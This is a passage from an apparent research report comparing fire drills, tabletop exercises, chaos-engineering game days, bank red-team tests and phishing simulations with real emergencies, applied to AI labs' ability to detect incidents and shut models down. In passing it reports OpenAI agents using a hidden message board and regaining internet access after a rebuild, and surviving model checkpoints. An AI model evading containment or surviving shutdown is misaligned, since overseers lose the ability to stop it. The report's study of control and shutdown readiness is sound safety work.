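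The comparison with an on-call team is weak in several places. People in visual search experiments decide alone, within seconds, hundreds of times in a row. An engineer can read logs, wake a colleague and think for ten minutes, so they should miss less. A pilot in a stall follows a known correct procedure, whereas OpenAI's staff had to judge whether a hacking test had gone too far, which may widen the gap. The mystery patient drills are perhaps the closest match, because front-line staff must pick out a rare danger from many similar harmless cases and then do something inconvenient about it. However, isolating a patient costs far less than halting a training run.

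A lab therefore can't correct its drill score by subtracting a percentage from these studies. The mammography result suggests that recognition alone could fall by about 18 percentage points outside a test. The experiment still needed on the decision to stop would give similar teams the same alert, tell only some of them that it was a test, and make stopping have the same consequences for all of them.

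## Do fire drills and tabletop exercises predict behaviour in real emergencies?

Office workers in fire drills usually start to leave within three minutes. In the few real office fires with comparable figures, they took more than five minutes on average, and in one of the World Trade Center towers they took 28. Fire researchers have therefore measured a gap between drills and real fires, though the comparison is rough. The evidence on tabletop exercises is thinner. In the most detailed study, on the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, health staff reported whether exercises had helped them, but the study did not compare their performance in an exercise with their performance on the night.

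### What a fire drill measures

Researchers divide an evacuation into pre-evacuation time, which runs from the first warning until people deliberately head for safety, and movement time, which is how long they then take to get there. *Investigating office buildings evacuations using unannounced fire drills* (Rahouti, Lovreglio and colleagues, 2021) reports 142 pre-evacuation times and more than 450 walking speeds from film of an unannounced drill in two office buildings at CERN, the physics laboratory in Switzerland. People set off sooner and went down the stairs faster than in earlier studies.

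Safety engineers use such figures to estimate how long a building takes to empty, and compare that with the time before smoke or heat makes escape impossible. Suppose a building's stairs fill with smoke after ten minutes, and people need six minutes to get out once they start moving. If they take two minutes to start, as in a drill, they have two minutes to spare, but if they take five, the last people are still on the stairs when the smoke arrives, even at the same walking speed.

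Engineers use drill data because they have little data from real fires. *A Pre-Evacuation Database for Use in Egress Simulations* (Lovreglio, Kuligowski and colleagues) compiles pre-evacuation times from 16 countries, covering 103 drills but only nine fires.

Drills leave out much of what makes a fire difficult. *Enhancing Egress Drills* (Gwynne, Boyce and colleagues, 2017) lists smoke, the lack of preparation and the presence of firefighters among the missing conditions. Planners also tend to repeat one scenario with every staircase open, so they learn little about which way people would go if one were blocked. If they vary the scenario, they get only one result for each.

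Official rules can make a drill easier still. Italian rules discourage drills when a building is overcrowded or has elderly or infirm people inside, and New Zealand requires drills to include all occupants but exempts people with disabilities. These exceptions protect people from falls and exhaustion, but they also leave out those who would probably have the most trouble in a fire. A lab that left its largest training run out of a shutdown drill would have the same problem, because its staff would find that run the hardest to stop.

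### Delays in drills and in fires

Rahouti and colleagues also list the average delays that earlier researchers recorded in 13 office evacuations:

| Evacuation | People measured | Alarm | Average delay before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight unannounced or partly unannounced drills | 1,352 | Yes | 0.5 to 2.4 minutes |
| Two announced drills in Finland | 42 | Yes | 2.0 and 2.7 minutes |
| Fire in a 14-storey building in Australia | 106 | No | 5.4 minutes |
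| World Trade Center, first group | 85 | No | 11.3 minutes |
| World Trade Center, second group | 46 | No | 28.4 minutes |

The average delay was longer in every fire than in any drill. But all ten drills had an alarm and none of the fires did, so the missing alarm may explain some of the gap. The World Trade Center averages are also unstable. Their standard deviations were 58 and 43 minutes, larger than the averages, so a few people who stayed for a very long time probably account for much of the delay. The Australian average is steadier, and it is twice the average for the slowest drill.

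Announcing a drill did not make people leave faster. Both Finnish groups were slower than those in seven of the eight other drills. This is weak evidence, since only 42 people took part and the buildings differed, but it fits the idea that labelling a test at an AI lab can lower effort as well as raise it. People who know there is no fire may finish an email before leaving.

The effects of practice and expectation are also hard to separate. *F.A.S.T*, which describes a crowd simulation tool, reports two evacuation exercises at a school. In one building, the first person came out 16 seconds after the alarm in the first exercise and 5 seconds after it in the second. The pupils may have learned what to do, or some may have been waiting for the alarm. The full evacuation, which ends when the last person is out, was only four seconds faster.

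*Where Drills Differ from Evacuations* (Kinateder, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compares records of 93 planned drills and 23 unplanned evacuations in Canadian office buildings over four years. The two differed in when they took place and in how long they reportedly took. Kinateder and colleagues warn that such records are often incomplete and unreliable. Some drills may leave no record. According to Gwynne and colleagues, Canada's Auditor General reported in 2009 that a third of government departments could not show that they had held their required yearly drill.

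Reviews find only weak evidence that drills train people. Gwynne and colleagues found very little research on how drills affect people's later performance, how much repeated drills add, or how often to hold them. A follow-up project consulted 30 experts from five countries. Its report, *The Future of Evacuation Drills* (Gwynne, Amos and colleagues, 2020), describes limited evidence of lasting benefits and says that people often see drills as a "tick-box exercise". *A scoping review and bibliometric analysis of methods for fire evacuation training* (Menzemer, Ronchi and colleagues, 2023) examined 73 sources and found that researchers measured performance too inconsistently to support more than qualitative trends.

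### The Cook County fire

On a Friday afternoon in October 2003, a fire that started on the 12th floor of the Cook County Administration Building, a 36-storey office tower in Chicago, killed six people. *Occupant Behavior and Evacuation during the Chicago Cook County Administration Building Fire* (Proulx and Reid, 2006) reports a survey of people who worked in the building. It drew 551 replies, 89 of them from people who had been inside during the fire.

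Of the staff who replied, 85% had taken part in a drill in the previous two years, but only about 20% of those who described the evacuation plan seemed to understand it. The plan was for people on the fire floor, the two floors above it and the five below it to move, and for everyone else to stay put unless told otherwise. Most people thought the procedure was to take the stairs. Almost half did not know that the stairwell doors would lock behind them, although every door had a sign about it.

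Staff gave up on the phased plan within minutes and told everyone over the loudspeakers to leave by the stairs. Firefighters at the 12th floor sent some people who were coming down the southeast stairwell back up. The smoke thickened, and the stairwell doors were locked. One man found an unlocked door on the 27th floor and called down to the others, but not everybody could climb that far. Firefighters later found the six people who died near the 20th to 24th floors.

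A drill that scored people on using the stairs would have measured the wrong thing for this fire. Half of the survivors who replied tried to take a lift, including 54% of those who had named the stairs as the correct procedure, and all but one of those who used a lift got out at the ground floor. The lifts could have been more dangerous in a different fire. A more useful drill would have had somebody try to leave the stairwell halfway down, which would have exposed the locked doors even if everyone had known about the drill in advance.

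The survivors were also slow to recognise the danger. Only 30% of those who answered the question thought at first that there was a fire or another emergency, and 36% thought the situation was not at all serious. They estimated that they took an average of five minutes to start leaving. That is close to the Australian figure, even though two-thirds of them heard at least one loudspeaker message. A warning therefore doesn't guarantee that people start leaving quickly, although these people never heard a building-wide alarm. The survey has no information on what the six people who died had understood.

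### Alarms that people learn to ignore

Repeated drills and false alarms may teach people to ignore a real alarm. Gwynne and colleagues call this the "cry wolf" effect and warn that frequent drills could eventually make performance worse, because people would come to associate the alarm with a drill. In the Canadian records, 93 of the 116 evacuations were planned drills, so someone who assumed that every evacuation was a drill would have been right four times in five. False alarms among the other 23 would make ignoring the alarm seem even safer.

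The size of the effect is uncertain. In the Cook County building, 74% of the staff who replied had heard the fire alarm before, but only 12% of the people inside during the fire at first thought it was a false alarm or a drill. Far more thought it was a minor problem or did not know what was happening, so too many drills can't explain most of the confusion.

An AI lab should still take the risk seriously, because its on-call staff may get more alerts in a week than an office worker gets fire alarms in a career. If the lab sends engineers a nightly test alert, the test should look different from a real alert, or the engineers may learn to dismiss both without reading them.

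### The harm that realistic drills can do

Making drills feel more urgent could narrow the realism gap, but it could also injure people. In a survey of the public, Menzemer, Vad Karsten and colleagues found that people with a higher opinion of their fire training also felt better prepared. The researchers suggested that trainers consider the lack of urgency and seriousness in simulated situations. Gwynne and colleagues point out, however, that a realistic rush down a crowded staircase could cause falls, severe stress or even a crush.

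Some American schools rehearse for shootings with simulated gunfire or actors playing gunmen. In *Impacts of school shooter drills on the psychological well-being of American K-12 school communities*, ElSherief, Saha and colleagues (2021) compared social media posts from 114 school communities before and after drills. Signs of depression, stress and anxiety rose by about 40% in the three months after drills. The researchers inferred moods from the wording of posts, which is less reliable than a clinical assessment. The result also doesn't separate frightening simulations from quiet practice at locking a classroom door, so it can't show how much of the harm came from realism.

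Engineers at a lab would not fear for their lives, so a convincing drill should harm them less. It could still cause real damage if, for example, an engineer who thought the attack was real cut off a service that customers depended on. Gwynne and colleagues consider a drill easier to justify when the people at risk also benefit from it. By that standard, a lab that frightens its staff to get a result for its board should at least give them a useful debriefing.

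### Two exercises before the Manchester Arena bombing

Health services in Manchester held two large exercises in March 2017. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop in which 108 people, mainly commanders, discussed how to handle about 400 casualties from two simultaneous incidents. A week later, Exercise Socrates simulated a bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport. It ran in real time, and staff had to distribute and treat 187 simulated casualties. Both exercises used a new plan for dividing patients among hospitals.

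On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment. The new plan was still under development, but health managers decided that night to follow it. One responder said they would not have done so without the confidence they had gained from Socrates.

In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed health staff who had responded to the 2017 terrorist attacks in Manchester and London. The survey ran from August to December that year and received 86 replies, 79 of them from Manchester responders. Most replies came from staff in acute hospitals, and 70% came from people who had worked in operational roles during the response. Thirty-six respondents had attended a recent exercise and 50 had not. The researchers also interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders, including 13 who had attended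 a recent exercise.

The two groups gave very similar accounts of how the response went:

| What staff rated or reported | Attended an exercise | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness of their own response | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Clear about their main role | 92% | 90% |
| Command, control and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Communication within their organisation | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Communication with other organisations | 3.42 | 3.64 |
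| How well their own training had prepared them | 3.61 | 3.06 |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. It is also the least surprising, because people who have just had extra training are likely to rate their training more highly. Those who attended were more likely to say that the response had revealed limitations in their plans (86% compared with 64%), which suggests they knew the plans better or looked at them more critically.

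The interviews are stronger evidence that the exercises helped. One responder had learned to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and was certain that this changed which patients went to surgery that night. Another said that a problem with blood transfusion came up in the exercise and staff solved it before the attack. These specific changes could plausibly have affected patients' survival, although nobody checked them against patients' records for the study.

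Staff valued the live exercise, Socrates, far more than the tabletop, Elsa. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 said it made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with 5 of the 13 who had attended Elsa. Part of the reason may be that most replies came from operational staff, and a tabletop for commanders had less to offer a surgeon or nurse. The eight people who had attended both exercises allow a fairer comparison, and the gap among them was much smaller, with five saying that Socrates had helped and three saying that Elsa had.

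Skryabina and colleagues conclude that their study provides "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. "Objective" is too strong, because staff volunteered to answer and judged their own performance months later, when they knew how the night had gone. Three of the researchers had also worked for the emergency response department of Public Health England, the agency that helped with the exercises, although they did not deliver them. However, the survey may have understated a real benefit, because people who had attended the exercises guided colleagues who had not. This would have improved the response of both groups and narrowed the difference between them.

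The study also has no scores from Elsa or Socrates, so it can't show whether the hospital that did best in March also did best in May. Anyone using exercises as a forecast would need to know that. The study is evidence about training, and the conditions were unusually favourable because the attack resembled the scenario and came only eight weeks later. One responder panicked for a couple of minutes before falling back on the training, and did not know whether it would have worked as well after six months.

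### Warnings that nobody acted on

Winchester Accord, a live counter-terrorism exercise in May 2016, exposed problems that recurred in the emergency response to the Manchester Arena bombing a year later. The public inquiry into the bombing, chaired by Sir John Saunders, examined the exercise, in which the police force's duty officer became overloaded and communication with the other emergency services broke down. On the night of the bombing, the duty officer was overloaded again. He declared a suspected marauding terrorist attack but did not tell the fire and ambulance services, and firefighters took more than two hours to reach the arena.

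Winchester Accord therefore predicted part of the real response quite well, by exposing a failure. As with labelled injections, a failure is more informative than a pass. If an AI lab's incident commander is overloaded in a drill, the lab should expect the same in a real attack unless it changes the commander's job.

The best-known American example is the Hurricane Pam exercise. In July 2004, federal, state and local officials spent five days in Baton Rouge planning their response to an imaginary hurricane that flooded New Orleans. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city and killed more than a thousand people across the region. In *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a committee of the US House of Representatives found that agencies had not fully applied the lessons of Pam.

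Pam's planners forecast the disaster well and could show what the city would need, such as rescue boats and shelter for people who could not leave. But they could not learn from a discussion whether agencies would obtain those things in time. The officials who took part might have given excellent answers and still failed a year later, because answering well in a planning session does not require anyone to actually provide buses.

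Such failures to follow up seem to be common. Skryabina and colleagues note that health organisations keep identifying the same lessons from exercises and real incidents, which suggests that they often do not act on them. *Evaluation of emergency drills effectiveness* (Zhuge, Ruzieva and colleagues, 2024) mentions a more encouraging case, a four-day exercise in New South Wales that simulated a new strain of flu. The H1N1 pandemic arrived eight months later, and the responders did well. Without a comparable group that had not held the exercise, it is hard to know how much the exercise helped.

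### What a tabletop is good for

Defenders of tabletops can reply that nobody designed them to forecast anything. A tabletop introduces a new plan under little pressure, brings together people who rarely meet and shows where their assumptions conflict. Participants often say the discussion and the contacts are the most valuable part. The Manchester interviews support this, since one responder recalled seeing familiar faces from Socrates on the night and saying, "okay, we've done this". Socrates was a live exercise, but a tabletop can also introduce people to one another. A security lead who has already met the head of research at an AI lab may need fewer phone calls to get a training run halted.

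This is a good reason to hold tabletops but also a reason not to count them as evidence of readiness, because a company can't defend an exercise as mere discussion and then cite it to a regulator as proof that it can respond. Their value also depends on someone fixing the gaps found in the discussion. A lab could report how many problems its last tabletop revealed and how many it has since fixed. These figures would be a better indication of its readiness than the number of executives who attended.

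*Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness* (Adini, Goldberg and colleagues, 2012) assessed the preparedness of 24 Israeli hospitals on 490 criteria, but did not compare any of the scores with a response to a real emergency. Scores for training and drills correlated strongly with overall preparedness for the same kind of emergency (coefficients from 0.70 to 0.93). Part of that correlation arises because the overall score included the training and drill scores. Some of the criteria also recorded only whether training had taken place, such as whether 70% of emergency department staff had attended a course.

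Participants' opinions of drills are no substitute for evidence of how people behave in real emergencies. Zhuge and colleagues surveyed 1,859 staff at disease control centres in north-eastern China, and 53% rated their drills' effectiveness as low, a category that included everyone who chose the middle of a five-point scale. Staff who reported poor equipment and facilities had more than twice the odds of giving a low rating. The survey mostly measures what staff thought of how their organisations ran drills, and a well-equipped drill could still be a poor predictor of behaviour.

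Savoia and colleagues also point out that evaluators watch individuals but usually want to judge a whole organisation. At OpenAI, an evaluator who graded each team separately could have given two of them good marks for spotting the agents' message board, and missed that the leaders in charge did not know about it. Savoia and colleagues recommend outside evaluators who can find the root cause of a failure, and measures that many organisations use in the same way. They also suspect that tabletops are poor at measuring how people perform manual tasks, and that full-scale exercises are poor at measuring how they respond to slow events such as pandemics, but they admit they have little evidence beyond intuition.

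A labelled shutdown exercise is an AI lab's closest equivalent to an ordinary fire drill. Both test the signal and a familiar procedure, but neither tests a decision that requires a real sacrifice, since an office worker loses almost nothing by leaving a desk for ten minutes. Fire plans cover verification, the last step of the response chain, more thoroughly than many incident plans do. The Cook County plan assigned two people on each floor to search the toilets and storage rooms, and wardens to account for everyone at a meeting point outside. A lab could likewise assign somebody to search for surviving copies of a model after a shutdown.

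A tabletop exercise mainly tests decision-making. If the participants disagree about who may halt a training run, the lab has found a fault that would also slow its response to a real attack. Agreement on who has that authority doesn't show whether that person would give the order with a product launch due the next morning.

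## Do security game days and live attack exercises come closer to real attacks?

Live exercises come closer to real attacks than tabletops do, because real equipment fails or somebody really breaks in, and staff have to work out what has happened. It is much less certain that the results predict how an organisation will handle a real event. Netflix did well in a large outage after rehearsing a similar one, but no company appears to have published a comparable example involving an attack exercise and a later attack. Phishing simulations, the best-measured unannounced tests in security, suggest that one test result predicts the next only modestly.

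### How a game day runs

A game day starts with a hypothesis about how a system will cope with a particular fault. Engineers limit how many users the fault can affect and set a rule for stopping the exercise. They then cause the fault, measure what happens and repair whatever broke. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how software carries out most of these steps at Netflix.

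In their example, the hypothesis is that people can still watch videos when the service that stores their place in each video fails. The software picks 1% of active users at random and makes the service fail for them, while another 1% serve as a control group. It counts how many people in each group manage to start a video, and stops the experiment early if the fault is hurting too many users. Experiments run only on weekdays between nine and five, and together they may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region.

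One such experiment slowed a component's responses by about 0.9 seconds. The program that relied on the component was set to wait much longer than it needed to, so slow requests soon occupied all its capacity and it began rejecting new ones. The engineers solved this by shortening the wait.

The control group is a strength because it separates the effect of the fault from ordinary variation, which a fire drill can't do. But these experiments mainly test whether software copes without human help. Nobody has to recognise a danger or decide to stop anything, and because the experiments run only during office hours, the results don't cover nights or weekends.

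Amazon's exercises involved people from the start. Jesse Robbins designed the company's GameDay programme in the early 2000s, and in a panel discussion in Communications of the ACM he describes cutting the power to a whole data centre. Staff knew a few months ahead that a data centre would go down, but not which one or exactly when. For one exercise, Robbins wrote a minute-by-minute script for a fire, and organisers posing as building managers phoned the operations staff with updates. Some exercises knocked out the monitoring tools that should have told staff about the failure, which Robbins considers a classic defect. An AI lab could have the same defect if its monitor ran on the machines it was supposed to watch, and a planted alert would not reveal it.

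Google's yearly exercise lasts three or four days, and staff learn which week or month it will take place three to four months in advance. *Weathering the Unexpected*, in Communications of the ACM, describes one built around an imaginary earthquake near the company's headquarters. Organisers took down a data centre, and some teams tried to move their services to their office workstations. But the organisers had also disconnected the offices, and most teams couldn't log in to their workstations because the outage had broken the login systems. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over on-call duty, but the outage had also affected the system needed to redirect alerts to them.

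The first time Google tested its emergency communications plan, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people called in, and Google discovered that the line could hold only 40. A discussion would probably have missed both problems, because the written plan looked fine.

Google pages its engineers during these exercises but tries to mark the pages as tests, so that nobody puts a drill ahead of an unplanned fault. In one exercise, organisers shut down the building that housed the paging system. Thousands of pages piled up and then went out all at once, and engineers could not tell which were real. On a normal game day, engineers have a real fault to repair but the alert is labelled as a test, so the exercise tests how well they repair faults better than how well they recognise them.

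Google also exempts services it already knows would fail, because it considers them to have failed in advance. This spares users a pointless outage but can inflate the pass rate. If a company exempts 20 of its 100 services and 76 of the other 80 pass, the pass rate is 95% among those tested and 76% overall.

### Did the drills predict real outages?

Netflix offers the clearest comparison between drills and real failures. For years it has run Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down random servers during working hours, and its engineers learned to build services that survive the loss of one. Netflix rents Amazon's data centres, and on Christmas Eve 2012 an Amazon engineer deleted data needed by the load balancers, which spread incoming requests across servers. The Register (2013) reported that 6.8% of Amazon's load balancers were out of action at the worst point. Practice at losing single servers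 was little help, and Netflix customers could not choose and start videos.

Netflix responded with an exercise called Chaos Kong, which simulates the loss of an entire Amazon region. According to *What Chaos Engineering Is and Isn't*, Amazon would not let Netflix switch off a real region because other customers were using it. Netflix instead redirected its own traffic as if the region had gone down. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that Netflix did this about once a month.

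On September 20, 2015, an Amazon outage disrupted several well-known companies for hours. Netflix was down for only a few minutes, and Cameron (2018), in *How Netflix Adopted the New Mindset of Software Failure as the Rule*, credits its failure drills. This is good evidence that rehearsing a failure can prepare a company for that failure. But it is only one event, and Netflix had also built the ability to serve customers from other regions, which would have helped even without rehearsal. The drills probably helped most by keeping that ability working.

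Passing a drill may not show that a system can handle even a different failure of the same service. Netflix engineers once made a service return errors, and the rest of the system coped well. Later, in a real incident, that service's servers disappeared from the directory that other programs use to find them. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues describe this as a limit of their tools, which could imitate only one kind of error at each point. In his slides *Embracing Failure*, Josh Evans, then a Netflix director, lists other problems that fault injection doesn't cover well, including bad software releases and configuration mistakes. He also says the region exercise was not a true simulation, because Netflix moved its traffic in stages and a real outage might not allow that.

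Old results also lose value as the system changes. Netflix engineers change the company's software and settings hundreds of times a day, so it automates its experiments and repeats them.

A real failure may be harder for responders in ways that no planned fault reproduces. The engineering blog Kitchen Soap (2011) argues that game days don't impose the mental load of a real failure, when staff have to make sense of something they have never seen. Google had been rehearsing disasters for years before Hurricane Sandy, but Kripa Krishnan, who runs the exercises, told Network Computing that the storm "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

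### Why a fault is not an adversary

Chaos Monkey chooses its targets at random. Communications of the ACM's *The Antifragile Organization* explains that the program makes a random draw every hour, and that a team can lower the odds of its service being selected or opt out entirely. A real attacker would benefit from knowing which services had opted out.

Suppose a company has 100 services, and one of them would bring down all the others if it failed. A test of 20 services chosen at random has an 80% chance of missing the dangerous one. That matters little if the company fears only random faults, since those will seldom hit it either. But an attacker who studies the company for a month can find the weak service and attack it directly, even if all 20 tested services passed.

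Redundancy also protects less against an attacker than against random failures. If three backups each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, all three should be down together about one time in a million. But an intruder with an administrator password that works on all three can switch them off within a minute.

An adversary, unlike a fault, can also try to avoid detection. Netflix judges the health of its system mainly by how many people start a video each second, and a serious fault soon changes that number. Someone could copy an AI lab's model weights while every measure of the lab's service stayed normal. An adversary can also look for a new way to cause trouble after engineers fix the first problem. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within 48 hours of the July rebuild.

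Faults and attacks can still look alike at first. According to an engineering book from Google, automation without a safety check can make sudden, drastic changes that resemble the work of a malicious person. Game days therefore build skills that staff would need in an attack, such as finding out what has changed and restoring a system from a clean copy. A company has to hire attackers to learn whether its staff would notice someone trying to avoid detection.

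### How regulators test banks

Financial regulators oversee some of the most demanding live attack exercises. The Bank of England introduced its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a common European framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the financial firms that authorities select to undergo such an exercise, generally at least every three years.

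The schemes differ in detail but follow similar steps. A small control team inside the bank knows about the test and agrees its scope with the authority. Threat intelligence specialists study which criminal or state groups would plausibly attack the bank, and write scenarios based on how those groups behave. A red team then attacks the bank's live systems while the bank's defenders know nothing about the test. Under the EU's detailed rules for DORA, the attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses.

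This design addresses several faults of an ordinary drill. The defenders can't prepare for a particular day, and the twelve weeks include many nights, weekends and false alarms. The attackers choose their own route within the scope, so they can look for a weak service that a random test would miss. If the defenders notice something in the ninth week, the bank also learns how long the attackers went unnoticed, which it couldn't learn from a planted alert.

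The control team can help a red team that gets stuck, for example by giving it access that it failed to gain. This lets a bank that blocked the initial intrusion still test its inner defences. But the bank then needs to score each stage separately, because a red team that reached the payment system with help has not shown that a real attacker would get there. The exercise still shows whether anyone would notice an attacker who did.

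The Bank of England publishes summaries of the weaknesses its tests have exposed, including problems with detecting and responding to intrusions. The summaries don't name the firms, so outsiders can't check whether the banks whose defenders missed the red team later suffered more real breaches. Regulators may be able to, since they receive both the test results and the incident reports. But at one test every three years, a single bank would need 15 years to collect five results.

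### What phishing simulations can forecast

Phishing simulations provide the large samples that bank tests lack. A company sends its staff a fake phishing email and records who clicks the link and who reports the message. Staff may know that the company sometimes runs such tests, but if the fake is good, they can't tell whether a particular email is a test.

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. Employees clicked on 5.7% of the emails, but 32% of employees clicked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to click on every email, about 37% would have clicked at least once. The clicks were therefore only mildly concentrated among careless people, and someone who passed one test could easily fail another.

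A larger set of records shows how well one result predicts the next. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020:

| What the person did with one email | Chance of doing the same or starting to with the next |
|---|---|
| Clicked | 20% clicked |
| Did not click | 9% clicked |
| Reported it | 43% reported |
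| Did not report it | 4% reported |

People who clicked in one campaign were twice as likely as the others to click in the next, but four out of five of them did not. The people who hadn't clicked were a much larger group, so they still accounted for roughly three-quarters of the next campaign's clicks. Reporting was a far better predictor, since people who reported one test were ten times as likely as the others to report the next. A security team looking for people who will raise the alarm can therefore learn more from who reported the last test than from who clicked.

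Most of the link between one click and the next came from lasting differences between people. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking itself raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The link was stronger when consecutive emails used similar persuasion tactics, so a score on one kind of email is a weaker guide to another kind.

In a phishing test, the choice of email can affect the failure rate more than staff training does. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an eight-month experiment that used ten different emails with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system. Dull emails caught 1% to 2% of recipients, and the most tempting caught more than 30%. Training that appeared after a click lowered the average failure rate by only 2%. A manager could therefore cut the failure rate sharply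 by sending duller emails, even if staff were no harder to deceive.

None of these three studies measured how often employees clicked on real phishing links, so they can't show whether simulated clicks predict real compromise. The two are also only loosely related, because a stolen password may be useless if the account needs a second proof of identity, and a criminal may write a more convincing email than the security team did.

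Click rates may also be the wrong thing to forecast. If an attacker writes to 100 employees and each has a 10% chance of clicking, at least one click is practically certain. Even if each has a 5% chance, the probability of at least one click is above 99%. But the company can change how soon somebody reports the email. In Lain and colleagues' experiment, about 10% of the reports came in within five minutes of the email's arrival, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimate that if 100 people received the same email, somebody would very probably report it within five minutes.

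The experiment also provides some evidence about how employees report real attacks. During its last five months, employees sent in 918 reports of genuine phishing emails, which the researchers traced to 252 large campaigns, so staff weren't reporting only the tests. The study doesn't compare each person's reporting of simulated and real emails, so it can't show whether the people who were best at reporting one were also best at reporting the other. Companies with a report button already have the records needed to check this.

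Being tested may even have made some people less careful. In the same experiment, half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for an email, and that half clicked 16% more often overall than the other half. Among questionnaire respondents who remembered the page, 43% said that seeing it had made them feel safe. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) reviews earlier studies of such training, some of which found that failure rates fell, some that they stayed the same and some that they rose. Hydari and colleagues also suspect that failing without consequences can embolden people, though they found that a well-designed training page could largely remove the effect. After a drill, an AI lab should at least ask its engineers whether they now think somebody else is dealing with the problem.

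### What still separates an exercise from an attack

Even the best live exercise follows rules that a real attacker would ignore:

| | Game day | Bank attack test | Phishing simulation | Real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target | Planners, or chance | The red team, within an agreed scope | Planners | The attacker |
| What staff know | A test is coming | Nothing, unless they work it out | Tests happen sometimes | Nothing |
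| When it ends | When planners call it off | After a set period | After a click or a report | When somebody stops it, or the attacker has finished |
| Cost of failing | Usually a brief disruption | Mostly repairs and embarrassment | A training page | Money, data or the model itself |

Planners tend to remove the parts of an exercise that would do the most harm. Lain and colleagues' partner company had planned a ninth email imitating a fraudulent message from the chief executive, but cancelled it because it caused confusion inside the company. That confusion might have been the experiment's most informative result, because a real attacker would not have cancelled the email. A bank's red team can't bribe a cashier or destroy customer records, and it leaves after a few months, whereas a foreign intelligence service may be willing to wait for years.

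The rules affect the later steps of a response more than the early ones. A covert red team can show fairly well whether a signal appears and whether somebody recognises it. But if the defenders are about to disconnect a payment system, the control team has good reason to step in and tell them it is a test. The bank then learns that its staff were willing to act, which is valuable, but not whether the disconnection would have worked.

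### Attack exercises at AI labs

AI labs have no widely accepted equivalent of TIBER-EU. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted wanted to change that with specifications for top-tier red-teaming. They also ranked incident response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, while tools for studying how an AI system might attack the infrastructure it runs on came fifth. The ranking calls for some caution because three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI labs, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. The authors disclose this, and the research organisation RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias.

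The attack exercises that labs have described mostly test software. Anthropic's published figures from its internal red-team exercise cover how its monitor and filter handled five transcripts, but not how staff would have responded to an ongoing attack. In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker, an AI model trained to look for prompt injections that would work against the web-browsing agent in its Atlas browser. When the attacker succeeds, OpenAI can train the agent to resist that attack and then repeat the process.

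Automated attackers can make thousands of attempts, while a bank gets one test in three years, so they avoid the small sample sizes that limit every other kind of exercise. Unlike Chaos Monkey, they can also adapt. But their attempts show only how the model holds up under attack. A lab could run ten thousand of them in a weekend without paging an engineer, and it would learn nothing new about how its on-call team responds.

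## Can a drill show that a model will really be shut down?

A drill at an AI lab can end before anyone stops a real model, just as bank attack tests often end before anyone disconnects a payment system. A lab can test its shutdown separately, and such tests can predict real performance well when only equipment is involved. Emergency generators at American nuclear plants have done about as well in real power failures as their test records suggested. But shutting down a model also depends on things an equipment test leaves out, such as knowing where every copy is running.

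### What has to work

A shutdown requires five things. Someone needs the authority to order it. The lab needs a list of every running copy, a technical means of stopping each one, and an idea of which other services will fail when the model goes offline. Afterwards, it needs proof that no copy is still running.

The convenient way to test all this is to start a spare copy of the model on a stand-in cluster, send the stop command and watch the copy stop. That checks one part properly:

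| Part of the shutdown | What a lab needs to know | What stopping a test copy shows |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may order the stop, and whether staff will obey at once | Nothing, because nobody minds losing a test copy |
| List of copies | Where the model is running, including forgotten experiments | Nothing, because the engineers have just started the copy themselves |
| Technical means | Whether the command works and the copy stays off | That it works on this kind of machine |
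| Knock-on effects | Which products and customers depend on the model | Nothing, because nothing depends on a test copy |
| Proof | Whether any copy has survived | Only that this one has not |

Even the technical result may not carry over to the full model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut down from a single point. Suppose the stop command works on each copy 99% of the time. A test on one copy will nearly always pass, but if 300 copies are running and the command fails independently on each, the first attempt has only about a 5% chance of stopping them all. If the failures were random, a second attempt would stop most of the remaining copies, but it would not stop a copy missing from the list of running copies.

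The list is hard to keep because a model exists in many forms. Besides the public service, there may be training runs, evaluations, internal tools, models derived from the original, and saved checkpoints that an engineer could load again. In July, OpenAI found one more checkpoint six days after the reported shutdown of the whole model family. OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. These steps make the model harder to restart, and a lab would have no reason to practise them on a spare copy.

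### Ninety minutes in June

On June 12, 2026, the US government put Anthropic through an unplanned test of its ability to withdraw a model. The test involved Mythos 5, then one of the company's two most advanced models, and Fable 5, a version built on it and newly released to the public. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to give restricted information about cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had found only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

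The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, gives the times of the two main contacts:

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
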